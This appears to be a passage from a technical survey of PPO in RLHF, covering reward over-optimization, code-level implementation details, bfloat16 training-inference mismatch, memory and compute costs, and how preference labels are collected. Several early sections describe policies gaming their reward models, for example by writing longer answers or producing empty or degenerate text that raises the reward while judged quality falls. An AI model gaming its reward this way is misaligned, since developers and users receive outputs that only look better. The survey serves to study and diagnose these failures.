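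Wang and colleagues report that the techniques extended stable training with the 7B reward model from 350 to 950 steps. The weakest baseline already had a small KL penalty, so the table shows the effect of the other two techniques. Reward shaping raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points but slightly lowered the style-controlled score. Much of the policy's gain in the extra steps was apparently in style, so the run may have lasted longer without avoiding over-optimization.

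The upper and lower halves of the table aren't comparable, because the runs with the 7B reward model trained an older policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, while those with the 72B reward model trained a newer and stronger 8B policy. The best checkpoints with the 72B reward model also came before step 950, so the step numbers don't show that those runs lasted longer. The lower half does show that leaving out all the techniques didn't hurt performance with the 72B reward model.

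In a separate, fairer experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same AceReason policy with each of their reward models, using the same recipe. Training with the largest, the 72B model, gave the best ArenaHard scores and kept answer length much steadier. With the 7B model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially under style control. The 72B model also led to AIME 2025 scores about 3% higher. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not reliably predict these differences, perhaps because most scores on it were already above 90.

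### Which failures belong to the reward

These cases can be roughly sorted by the total reward at the moment of failure. If the reward is still rising while judges like the answers less, the optimizer is working and the reward is at fault. This happened with pattern collapse in plain PPO, the two bad 1B runs, and the friendly, empty replies that Yuan and colleagues got from RRHF, which does not use PPO.

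If the reward falls, the reward model's errors can't be the whole explanation, because the policy is failing to increase the reward it was trained on. Examples include the collapses that Lin and colleagues struggled with in the 3B model and the failures on long mathematical reasoning, where a program checked the answers and repairs to the value model restored training. These are faults in PPO or its usual settings.

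It is harder to tell whether PPO or the reward model was at fault in the NVIDIA runs, since Wang and colleagues call the smaller reward models noisy as well as exploitable. Noise makes individual updates less reliable, which can destabilize an optimizer that would be stable with a cleaner signal. The usual remedies make the cause even harder to identify, because a KL penalty, a smaller learning rate and clipped rewards all keep the policy away from the region where the reward model fails. A developer who fixes a run by adjusting them may conclude that PPO was too sensitive when the reward model was too weak.

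For chat models trained on human preferences, the reward model probably causes most of the runs in which scores rise while the text gets worse, but few of the sudden drops in reward. Nobody has counted how often each happens. Training several PPO seeds against each of several reward models could separate the causes by showing whether failures depend on the reward model or the seed. Huang and colleagues have published their reward models for all four seeds at each size, so this experiment would need computing time but no new human labels.

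## Code details and numerical precision

A working PPO implementation involves dozens of choices beyond the one-line objective, and papers often leave them out. A run can fail because of one of these choices, or because two programs round the same calculation differently. Both problems show up as a falling reward, so a developer may blame the algorithm.

### Implementation choices on simulated robots

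The best-known evidence comes from simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine changes in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper left out or barely mentioned. They include rescaling the rewards, clipping the value model's loss, setting the initial weights in a particular way and gradually lowering the learning rate.

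They compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies instead of using a clip. They ran each algorithm with and without the code-level changes, and trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in this table.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
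| TRPO with code-level changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code-level changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the clip, with code-level changes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, standard PPO beats TRPO by 470 points. Removing the code-level changes lowers PPO's score by 371 points, or 79% of that lead. The loss is 60% of the lead on Humanoid and more than the whole lead on Walker2d, where PPO without the changes scores slightly below TRPO. The shares are different if the changes are added to TRPO instead. Adding them closes about half the gap on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and on Humanoid it raises TRPO's score well above PPO's. This second comparison somewhat favors TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of changes but gave PPO the standard one.

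With the same code details, PPO without clipping roughly matched standard PPO on two tasks but scored 13% lower on Walker2d, so clipping may still be useful. However, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the clipping range.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five tasks. They grouped choices that might interact, such as those about normalization, and tried random combinations within one group at a time. Varying everything at random gave very bad results. PPO's loss did better than the alternatives they tested on four of the five tasks, but they did not test TRPO. Starting the policy's last layer with much smaller weights, a choice that papers rarely mention, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%.

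Neither study is direct evidence about language models. The networks in the first study had two hidden layers of 64 units and started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already writes well. The robots also receive rewards throughout a task, while a language model in RLHF receives one score at the end of its response.

Some of the findings don't apply to language models. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each batch made little difference for robots, but it more than doubled the share of introductory programming problems that Xu and colleagues' model solved. KL penalties also did little for most of the robots. Clipping the value model's loss hurt the robots' performance at every threshold, yet PPO-max includes it. Still, the two studies show that "PPO" can refer to different algorithms, so a comparison with a PPO baseline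 is hard to interpret without the baseline's code.

### Four details in RLHF code

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details from their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. Four of them show how a seemingly minor choice can change what the policy learns.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time the code computes it. Suppose the code computes 0.10 for the old policy and 0.13 for the current one, although the weights haven't changed. PPO's ratio is then 1.3 instead of 1, and the usual clipping excludes a token with a positive advantage from the update before the policy has learned anything from it. Dropout makes the estimate of the KL penalty unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off in all three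 stages.

The choice of padding token can cause trouble as early as SFT. Training code pads short answers so that every answer in a batch has the same length, and it ignores the loss on the padding. Developers often use the end-of-answer token as padding. The code then also ignores the loss on the real end token, so the model never learns to stop. A developer who later sees PPO produce rambling answers may look for the cause in the KL penalty or the reward model.

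Answers without an end token cause another problem, because the reward model's output is meaningful only at that token. For one summary, the output was 0.65 at the end token but −4.63 a few words earlier. If the length limit had cut the summary off at the earlier point, PPO would have used a meaningless number as its reward.

The usual solution is to give every unfinished answer a fixed reward of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit. But −1 is a penalty only if finished answers score higher. In two of the printed examples, a reward model scored finished SFT summaries at −3.4 and −4.0. On that scale, the policy would get a higher reward by not finishing. The trained models learned to end their summaries, so this problem evidently did not persist.

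The fourth detail is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues found that it made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate against human-written ones, although at equal lengths the models did about equally well with and without it. They don't explain the shortening, but their formula suggests a reason:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m$$

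Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $r'_t$ is the whitened reward, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the tokens in the batch. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens and a score of 3 at the end, and the KL penalty is zero. Then $m$ is 0.1 and $s$ is about 0.54. The final reward becomes about 5.5, but each token that had no reward now gets −0.086. Ten extra tokens lower the total reward by 0.86, which favors shorter summaries. A negative mean would reverse the effect, so whitening doesn't always shorten answers.

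Huang and colleagues also provide evidence against the strong claim that PPO needs a careful search for settings with every new model. They used a single learning rate of 0.000003 for SFT, reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes, without searching for a better one. This worked except in the two over-optimized runs with the smallest model. However, most of their other PPO settings came from OpenAI's earlier project, which had run searches for each stage. Their result shows that good settings can carry over to new models on the same task, with short outputs, but it doesn't show that any reasonable settings will work.

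### How rounding changes a probability ratio

Most large models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range but has only 7 bits for the fractional part. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 4 and 8, the gap is $4 \times 2^{-7}$, or about 0.031.

A token with a probability of 0.7% has a log-probability of about −5, which falls in this range. If two programs round it to neighbouring values, the ratio between their probabilities is off by about 3%. Over a whole answer the ratios multiply, so 100 such errors with the same sign give

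$$e^{100 \times 0.03125} \approx 23$$

Real errors mostly have mixed signs, so they partly cancel. If the signs were random, 100 errors would typically change the product by a factor of about 1.4. The final rounding also matters less for likely tokens, because their log-probabilities are closer to zero, where floating-point numbers are more finely spaced.

Programs disagree because rounding makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is 258. A language model performs billions of such operations, and software optimized for speed may order them differently depending on the program or even the batch size.

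Numerical precision matters for reinforcement learning because most current systems use separate programs to generate rollouts and to train on them. The generating program, such as vLLM, is optimized to produce text quickly, while the training program has to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Even the first update therefore uses answers from a policy that differs slightly from the one being trained.

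### Collapse caused by mismatched software

The clearest test is a comparison with software that has no mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The researchers trained the same models on mathematical problems with rollouts from VeXact and from vLLM.

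The experiments began with REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clip. The model was a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Its training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but kept rising to 0.753 with VeXact.

A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters also failed under GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it depended on which program supplied the old policy's probability for the ratio:

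- When the training program recalculated it, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered and finally dropped almost to zero.
- When the code used vLLM's own figure, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

PPO's clip can't solve either problem. If the training program supplies both probabilities, the ratio starts at exactly 1, so the clip doesn't correct for the mismatch. If vLLM supplies the old probability, the ratio includes the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the training program's version of the policy, and the improvement may not appear when vLLM generates the next answers. In a small test of this explanation, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantages after an update, compared with none under VeXact.

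The KL divergence, which Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring, also gave poor warning in the recalculated version. Its estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for about 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

### FP16 and other repairs

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose replacing bfloat16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 has 10 fractional bits, so its numbers are eight times as finely spaced as bfloat16's. In the example above, 100 errors of the same sign would multiply the ratio by about 1.5 instead of 23. For whole answers, they measured a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16.

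The main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. The test was run in two training frameworks, and the table gives both peaks where both were reported.

| Training | Highest accuracy on training problems | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in bfloat16 | 73% and 84% | Yes |
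| The same, corrected token by token | 82% and 88% | Yes |
| The same, corrected by whole answer | 95% | No, but slow |
| FP16 for both programs | 99% | No |

The corrections multiply each update by the ratio of the probability computed by the training program to the one computed by the generating program. The whole-answer version discards any answer whose ratio exceeds 3. These ratios vary widely in bfloat16, which makes the updates noisy and learning slow. In FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered any more.

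Before training, the model scored about the same on mathematics tests in bfloat16, FP16 and a 32-bit format, so the gain from FP16 doesn't come from better answers. When Qi and colleagues kept bfloat16 for training but generated answers in 32 bits, training was stable too, although generation took nearly three times as long. This supports their claim that the disagreement between the programs harms training. FP16 also helped with a mixture-of-experts model, a 14-billion-parameter model and LoRA training.

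FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000 and rounds very small ones to zero. Standard software handles small gradients by scaling them up during the calculation and back down afterwards. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit may still cause problems for very large models.

Numerical precision may not fully explain the training-inference mismatch in mixture-of-experts models. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured differences consistent with bfloat16 rounding in an ordinary model but found many more extreme ones in a mixture of experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to another expert, and the effect then spreads through the remaining layers.

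They also show why a fixed cap on the correction treats tokens unevenly. Let $p$ be the training program's probability for a token, $q$ the generating program's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Rearranging this definition gives

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with $p$ at 0.99 but 2.5 for a token with $p$ at 0.10. A cap of 2 on the ratio would affect only the less likely token, even though the programs differ equally in both cases. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on the token's probability, so they cap $e^{\varepsilon}$ at $1+\lambda$ instead, where $\lambda$ is a constant they choose. This makes the cap on the ratio $1 + \lambda(1-p)$.

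This method had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models tested, but its cap needed a minimum width. Without one, the cap came so close to 1 for very likely tokens that it acted on rounding errors in the stored probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

It is less clear how the mismatch develops. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse and suggest using it as a warning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a part that changes with the trained model and a numerical discrepancy between the programs that stays roughly fixed. If that is right, the growth before a collapse comes from changes in the model rather than worsening numerical error.

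Some mismatches are reporting errors rather than rounding errors. Many programs sample only from the most likely tokens and scale up their probabilities so they add up to 1. If the kept tokens originally had a total probability of 0.9, each becomes 11% more likely. If the program reports the original probabilities, the trainer's ratios are wrong by that amount, and higher precision won't correct them.

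### Failures in very small models

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO and learned reward models to train five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three text collections. They report three kinds of failure.

In the first, the software silently marked the LoRA weights as untrainable. The policy still generated answers and the code still calculated losses, but the weights didn't change. A developer could easily see the flat reward curve and think PPO was failing to learn. The fix was to merge the fine-tuned weights into the model and add a new set of LoRA weights.

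The second was numerical overflow. In models below 200 million parameters, they report probability ratios above a million during the first steps in bfloat16, which they attribute to rounding when subtracting two similar log-probabilities. That explanation seems incomplete. A ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by 13.8, or about 440 rounding steps of 0.031. The run that failed this way in their comparison also had no reference model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number format. Their formula divides by the SFT model's probability instead of the old policy's, so its ratio measures total drift since the start of training.

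The third was degenerate text, a familiar result of the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. To prevent it, they whitened and clipped the rewards, skipped groups of answers with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever a parameter became infinite or undefined. The last measure can't detect degenerate text when all the parameters are still valid numbers.

With all the repairs and 32-bit arithmetic, the 15 runs finished without collapsing, but only three had a statistically significant gain in reward over SFT, and one had a significant loss. Each run lasted only 250 steps and used one seed. Haque and colleagues compared training with and without the repairs in only one case, the smallest model on simple children's stories, and the repaired run ended with a slightly lower reward than the SFT model. They show that PPO can run at this scale without collapsing,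 but give limited evidence that it is worth running.

### Which methods share these problems

Few of these problems are peculiar to PPO.

| Problem | Methods it can affect |
|---|---|
| Clipping the value model's loss | PPO and other methods with a value model |
| Whitening that adds a cost to each token | PPO code that whitens rewards token by token |
| Dropout left on | Any method that compares two probabilities for the same token, including GRPO |
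| No defined reward for unfinished answers | Any method that scores rollouts with this kind of reward model |
| Different probabilities in generation and training | Any method that calculates policy gradients from rollouts written by separate software |
| End token treated as padding | Every method that starts from SFT |
| LoRA weights frozen by mistake | Any method that loads them in the same way |

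When DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, it generates no rollouts, so it avoids the mismatch between programs. RAFT generates rollouts, but its supervised loss doesn't use the generating program's probabilities, so a small mismatch should do little harm.

The mismatch also probably didn't cause the trouble researchers reported in early 2023, since vLLM dates only from that year. It may well affect PPO today, but the experiments with VeXact and FP16 used REINFORCE, GRPO and similar methods without a value model, with rewards for correct answers to math problems. Chat answers are usually much shorter, so there are fewer tokens over which errors can multiply. Running PPO with a value model and a learned reward in both bfloat16 and FP16 would show how much of RLHF's instability comes from rounding.

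## Memory, computing time and failed runs

Even a successful PPO run must keep several large models in memory, and generating answers can take longer than training on them. Memory use and generation time are easy to measure, and better software has reduced both since 2023. Developers also pay for the runs they repeat or discard, and few of them publish the number of such runs.

### The memory for four 7B models

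Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With 16-bit arithmetic and Adam, the usual optimizer, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The other 12 hold three 32-bit numbers for the optimizer: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the squared gradient. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight. The total is therefore

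$$M = N\,(16\,n_{\text{trained}} + 2\,n_{\text{frozen}})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in each model, and $n_{\text{trained}}$ and $n_{\text{frozen}}$ count the models of each kind. With 7 billion parameters, a trained model takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| PPO without a value model | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
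| PPO | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and nearly all of the difference comes from training the value model. The two frozen models, the reward model and the reference model, need little memory by comparison.

The calculation assumes that all four models are the same size, which is often untrue. If the value and reward models had only 350 million parameters each, PPO with a 7B policy would need about 132 GB, only slightly more than DPO. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with its 175-billion-parameter policy, so the value model added very little to the memory needed at that scale.

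The totals also leave out activations, the intermediate results that the code keeps for calculating gradients, which can take up more memory than the models. In *ReaL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For each token in 512 answers of 2,048 tokens, storing one 2-byte number per vocabulary entry took about 250 GB across their cluster. As a result, they could train a value model of at most 13 billion parameters alongside a 70-billion-parameter policy.

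The measured saving from dropping the value model can be smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. *ESSAM* (2026) lists memory use of 314 for PPO and 213 for GRPO, apparently in gigabytes, when training the 7B version of Qwen2.5. That is a saving of 32%, compared with 44% in the calculation above. For the 3B version, the saving was 51%. Activations and other overheads probably explain the differences.

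### Fitting PPO into less memory

Developers can cut the 252 GB in several ways. The table assumes that the weights LoRA adds, called adapters, amount to 1% of the model's parameters.

| Arrangement | GPU memory for the models |
|---|---|
| Full training of policy and value model | 252 GB |
| The same, with the optimizer's numbers in ordinary computer memory | 84 GB |
| Adapters on the policy and value model, four full copies | 58 GB |
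| Adapters, with two full copies | 30 GB |
| Adapters, with one full copy | 16 GB |

Offloading, in the second row, moves the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter out of GPU memory. Total memory use stays the same, and training slows because data has to travel over a slower connection.

With adapters, the original weights stay frozen, so only the adapters need gradients and optimizer memory. Switching off the policy's adapter gives the reference model, and switching off the value model's adapter gives the reward model, so two full models are enough. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Efficient RLHF*. They trained a single model with two outputs, one that writes text and one that scores it, then added separate adapters for the policy and the value model. They call the result Hydra-PPO.

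Their measurements of Llama 7B on a machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs agree well with the calculation. Four copies of the model took 53.2 GB per GPU, and one copy took 15.9 GB. For full training, they estimated 111.8 GB per GPU by scaling up results from a smaller model. This is much lower than 252 GB because their software splits the optimizer's numbers across the eight GPUs. Dividing 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter by eight lowers the calculated figure to 105 GB.

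Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one. The time per answer fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47. All of this reduction came from generating and scoring answers, which took 4.88 seconds instead of 17.23, while the update still took about 1.5 seconds.

Sharing weights can also make training harder. When the policy and value model shared one adapter as well, Santacroce and colleagues found training highly unstable and needed several attempts to get workable settings. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this version had an expected win rate of 46.5% against the other methods, compared with 55.5% for separate adapters. Hydra-PPO beat ordinary PPO with adapters at 7 billion parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. They suspect a model of the smaller size can't do both jobs well.

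### Why generating answers is slow

A language model generates one token at a time, and for every token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. An A100 can read about 2 terabytes per second, so reading the 14 GB of weights in a 7B model takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is roughly 14 billion operations, which the same GPU can do in about 0.05 milliseconds. When generating a single answer, the GPU therefore spends more than 99% of the time waiting for data.

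Generating many answers at once saves time, because each read of the weights then produces one token for every answer. But every unfinished answer needs its own cache of earlier results, which takes about half a megabyte per token for Llama 2 7B. A hundred answers of 1,000 tokens therefore need about 50 GB. The four models PPO keeps in memory may not leave that much room, in which case it has to generate fewer answers at a time and runs more slowly.

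During the updates, the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, which lets it use its full computing power. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) estimate in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that generation makes up only about 20% of the computation in their set-up, with 256 prompt tokens and 256 answer tokens. Even so, generation can take much of the time.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took 80% of training time in a profile of Llama 2 7B on A100 GPUs. Their system puts the models on separate GPUs and generates text with vLLM. They compared it with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned and partly debugged. Their comparison table also includes ReaL, run both with a standard division of work across the GPUs and with one that its software searched for.

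| System | Policy | GPUs | Generation | Whole process | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 7B | 16 A800 | 590 s | 855 s | 69% |
| OpenRLHF | 7B | 16 A800 | 263 s | 471 s | 56% |
| DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 70B | 32 A800 | 3,473 s | 10,407 s | 33% |
| OpenRLHF | 70B | 32 A800 | 2,253 s | 4,489 s | 50% |
| ReaL, standard division | 7B | 16 H100 | 44 s | 123 s | 36% |
| ReaL, searched division | 7B | 16 H100 | 16 s | 64 s | 25% |
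| ReaL, standard division | 70B | 128 H100 | 242 s | 547 s | 44% |
| ReaL, searched division | 70B | 128 H100 | 185 s | 383 s | 48% |

The times from the two papers aren't comparable because the hardware, batches and answer lengths differ. Within each paper, the share of time spent on generation depends heavily on the software. The ReaL times for the 7B policy already include a technique that launches many small GPU operations together. Without it, generation took 105 of 183 seconds, or 57%, under the standard division. With the same models and GPUs, generation can therefore take more than half the time or only a quarter.

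These tests probably understate the problem for reasoning models. Mei and colleagues made every answer run to the same maximum length, whereas real answers vary and a batch may have to wait for the longest one. Longer answers also need more steps, and extra GPUs can't run those steps in parallel because the tokens of an answer must be generated in order. When Mei and colleagues added GPUs to a fixed task with a 7B policy, speed rose less than proportionally because generation became the bottleneck.

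### How much faster the software became

Yao and colleagues report that RLHF systems in 2023 often used less than 5% of the hardware's capacity. On eight 40 GB A100s, DeepSpeed-Chat ran the PPO stage 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, a competing system, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as a standard Hugging Face set-up. OpenRLHF was in turn 1.8 times as fast as a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat on models with 7 billion parameters, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast on models with 13 to 70 billion.

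Mei and colleagues presented ReaL at a conference in 2025 and tested it on up to 128 H100s. It reached up to 3.58 times the throughput of earlier systems. The divisions of work it found by search beat the standard one by 54% on average, and by 81% when the combined length of prompt and answer rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. *HybridFlow* (2024), which introduced the widely used open-source system verl, claims 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of its competitors.

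Multiplying these gains together would be misleading because each group chose its own competing systems and settings, and the largest figures usually come from comparisons with a system that performed badly in one configuration. Still, the results make it fairly clear that PPO training has become faster, and complaints from early 2023 about its slowness are partly about software that developers have since replaced.

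### What ReMax saved by removing the value model

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much memory and computing time the value model takes by training without one. For each prompt, the method samples one answer as usual and generates another by always choosing the most probable token. The difference between their rewards replaces the advantage, so the sampled answer counts as good if it earns the higher reward.

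For Llama 2 7B, the value model and everything needed to train it took up 46% of PPO's GPU memory, close to the 44% calculated above. The reward model took up 4%. The runs below used four 80 GB A800 GPUs and made one pass through 33,000 samples of 512 tokens.

| Method | Offloading | Largest batch | Generation per step | Updates per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | Did not fit | | | |
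| ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 hours |
| PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 hours |
| ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 hours |

Li and colleagues report that ReMax was 1.6 times as fast as PPO. This compares PPO with offloading to ReMax without it, which is fair for someone with exactly four such GPUs. When both used offloading, ReMax was about 1.45 times as fast. On a single GPU, where both needed offloading, it was 1.4 times as fast, taking 9.1 hours compared with 12.8 for PPO. DPO took 1.4 hours on the four GPUs.

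The saving in time isn't guaranteed elsewhere. If $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the time to generate one answer and $t_{\text{back}}$ the time to update one model, Li and colleagues estimate the cost of a step as

$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{back}} \qquad\qquad \text{ReMax: } 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$$

ReMax is faster than PPO only if an update takes longer than generating an answer. That was true here because answers were short and offloading slowed PPO's updates. In Hu and colleagues' 7B runs, generation took longer than training, so ReMax's second answer could take more time than removing the value model saves, unless the system generates both answers together. GRPO has the same trade-off because it generates a group of answers to each prompt, which made the batch eight times as large in Mei and colleagues' tests.

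ReMax also removes at least four settings, including the clip range, $\lambda$ and the value model's learning rate. It reached about the same reward as PPO in this experiment.

### PPO beside SFT and pretraining

Whether PPO takes a lot of computing depends on what it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues report the computing for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The last column converts the figures using the common rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

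| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Equivalent training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% | 0.4 billion |
| PPO | 60 | 1.6% | 5 billion |
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | 300 billion |

OpenAI's PPO run took twelve times as much computing as SFT. PPO has to generate its own training text, run that text through the other models and update the policy several times on each batch. OpenAI also mixed in training on pretraining text, which is included in the figure. PPO still used much less computing than pretraining, because the policy was trained on tens of thousands of prompts, while GPT-3 was pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

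A university group that downloads an open model pays nothing for pretraining, so PPO is its main computing expense. Yao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model through all three stages on eight 40 GB A100s, using a 350-million-parameter reward model. SFT took 2.5 hours, the reward model 15 minutes and PPO 10.8 hours, or about 80% of the total. On 80 GB GPUs, the PPO stage took 9 hours and cost about $290 at Microsoft's cloud prices. A 66B model cost about $1,620 on eight GPUs. These prices cover one pass through 131,900 prompts with short answers and exclude failed runs and human labelling.

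Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of the total. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into R1 in 2025 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the approximately 2.8 million used to train V3. In December 2025 it put V3.2's post-training compute budget at more than 10% of its pretraining compute. These shares aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's 1.6%, since GPU-hours include the time GPUs spend waiting during generation, and post-training covers more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used GRPO, largely with verifiable rewards. The growth therefore reflects developers' choice to do more reinforcement learning, and is little indication of whether PPO on human preferences now needs more compute.

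### Sweeps, repeated seeds and abandoned runs

The costs so far are for one successful run. A developer with a new model usually has to try several settings first, and needs to repeat runs with different random seeds to tell a better setting from a lucky run.

A modest search over three KL weights and two learning rates, the range that Dong and colleagues tried for their PPO baseline, would take 18 runs if each combination were run with three seeds. At $290 per run, training the 13B model would cost about $5,200. Eighteen runs at the scale of InstructGPT would take 1,080 petaflop/s-days, or 30% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that they used a fraction of GPT-3's computing even with experimental runs included, but they give figures only for the finished models.

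Failed runs add to the cost. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a developer needs $1/p$ runs on average to get one success. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs at 1 billion parameters went wrong, a rate that would double the cost, though apparently none of their eight larger runs did.

Few other counts have been published, and they come from quite different situations. Zhou and colleagues ran PPO with a filtered policy update three times, and two of the runs collapsed. Lin and colleagues mention more than 20 runs in their search for a KL weight. Santacroce and colleagues mention "multiple attempts" on one dataset, where PPO still learned to repeat its answers, but give no number.

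Nobody can estimate a general failure rate from these. The way researchers choose their final models also hides failures. Santacroce and colleagues took each PPO model from the point of highest reward before any obvious divergence, so a run that later diverged could still produce a good result.

A collapse may waste only part of a run. Each time Lin and colleagues restarted, they lost three iterations and used another on the value model, and the next collapse usually came 10 to 20 iterations later. About four in every 11 to 21 iterations therefore brought no lasting progress, which adds roughly a quarter to a half to the computing time needed for the useful ones.

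Developers can also search for good settings with less computing by testing them on a smaller model or stopping weak runs early, as Zheng and colleagues did. Mei and colleagues point out that a fixed number of GPUs can either finish one run sooner or try more settings side by side. Once generation is the bottleneck, adding GPUs to a run speeds it up less than proportionally, so several small runs at once often use the hardware better than one large run. However, several of the collapses described earlier came late in runs that had looked healthy, so a setting that does best after a few hundred steps may still fail in the full run.

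Other methods also need hyperparameter searches and repeated seeds. On Li and colleagues' hardware, a DPO run took about half as long as a PPO run, so the same 18 trials would take about half the time. PPO also has more settings to search, and trying three values for each of the four that ReMax removes would make a full grid 81 times larger. A search that large is impractical, so most developers keep values that someone else chose for another model.

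## How human rankings are collected and what they cost

Labellers do most of their work before PPO begins, and DPO needs the same kind of comparisons that are used to train a reward model. The price of those comparisons is therefore a cost of human preference data in general rather than of PPO. It depends mostly on how much labellers have to read and record, and "fine-grained ranking" can refer to several quite different tasks.

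### Four kinds of finer feedback

The simplest label is a choice between two answers, which records at most one bit of information. If a labeller prefers an answer to the career prompt with five concrete ideas to one that says "stay positive" in five ways, the label doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was or whether it contained a mistake. Developers have asked labellers for more detail in four ways.

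| Kind of feedback | What a labeller does with answers to the career prompt | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering many answers | Reads six answers and puts them in order from best to worst | How each answer compares with all the others |
| Grading the preference | Reads two answers and marks the first as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" | The size of the gap |
| Rating separate qualities | Gives one answer 3 out of 5 for correctness and 5 for clarity | The reasons behind a preference |
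| Marking spans of text | Highlights the claim that every employer must offer a sabbatical and labels it a factual error | The place and type of each fault |

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting preference data. Rankings compare answers with each other, while ratings score each answer on its own. Developers usually train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information. They can turn ratings into preference pairs by matching a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one, but two answers that both score 4 give no pair, even if the labeller would have preferred one.

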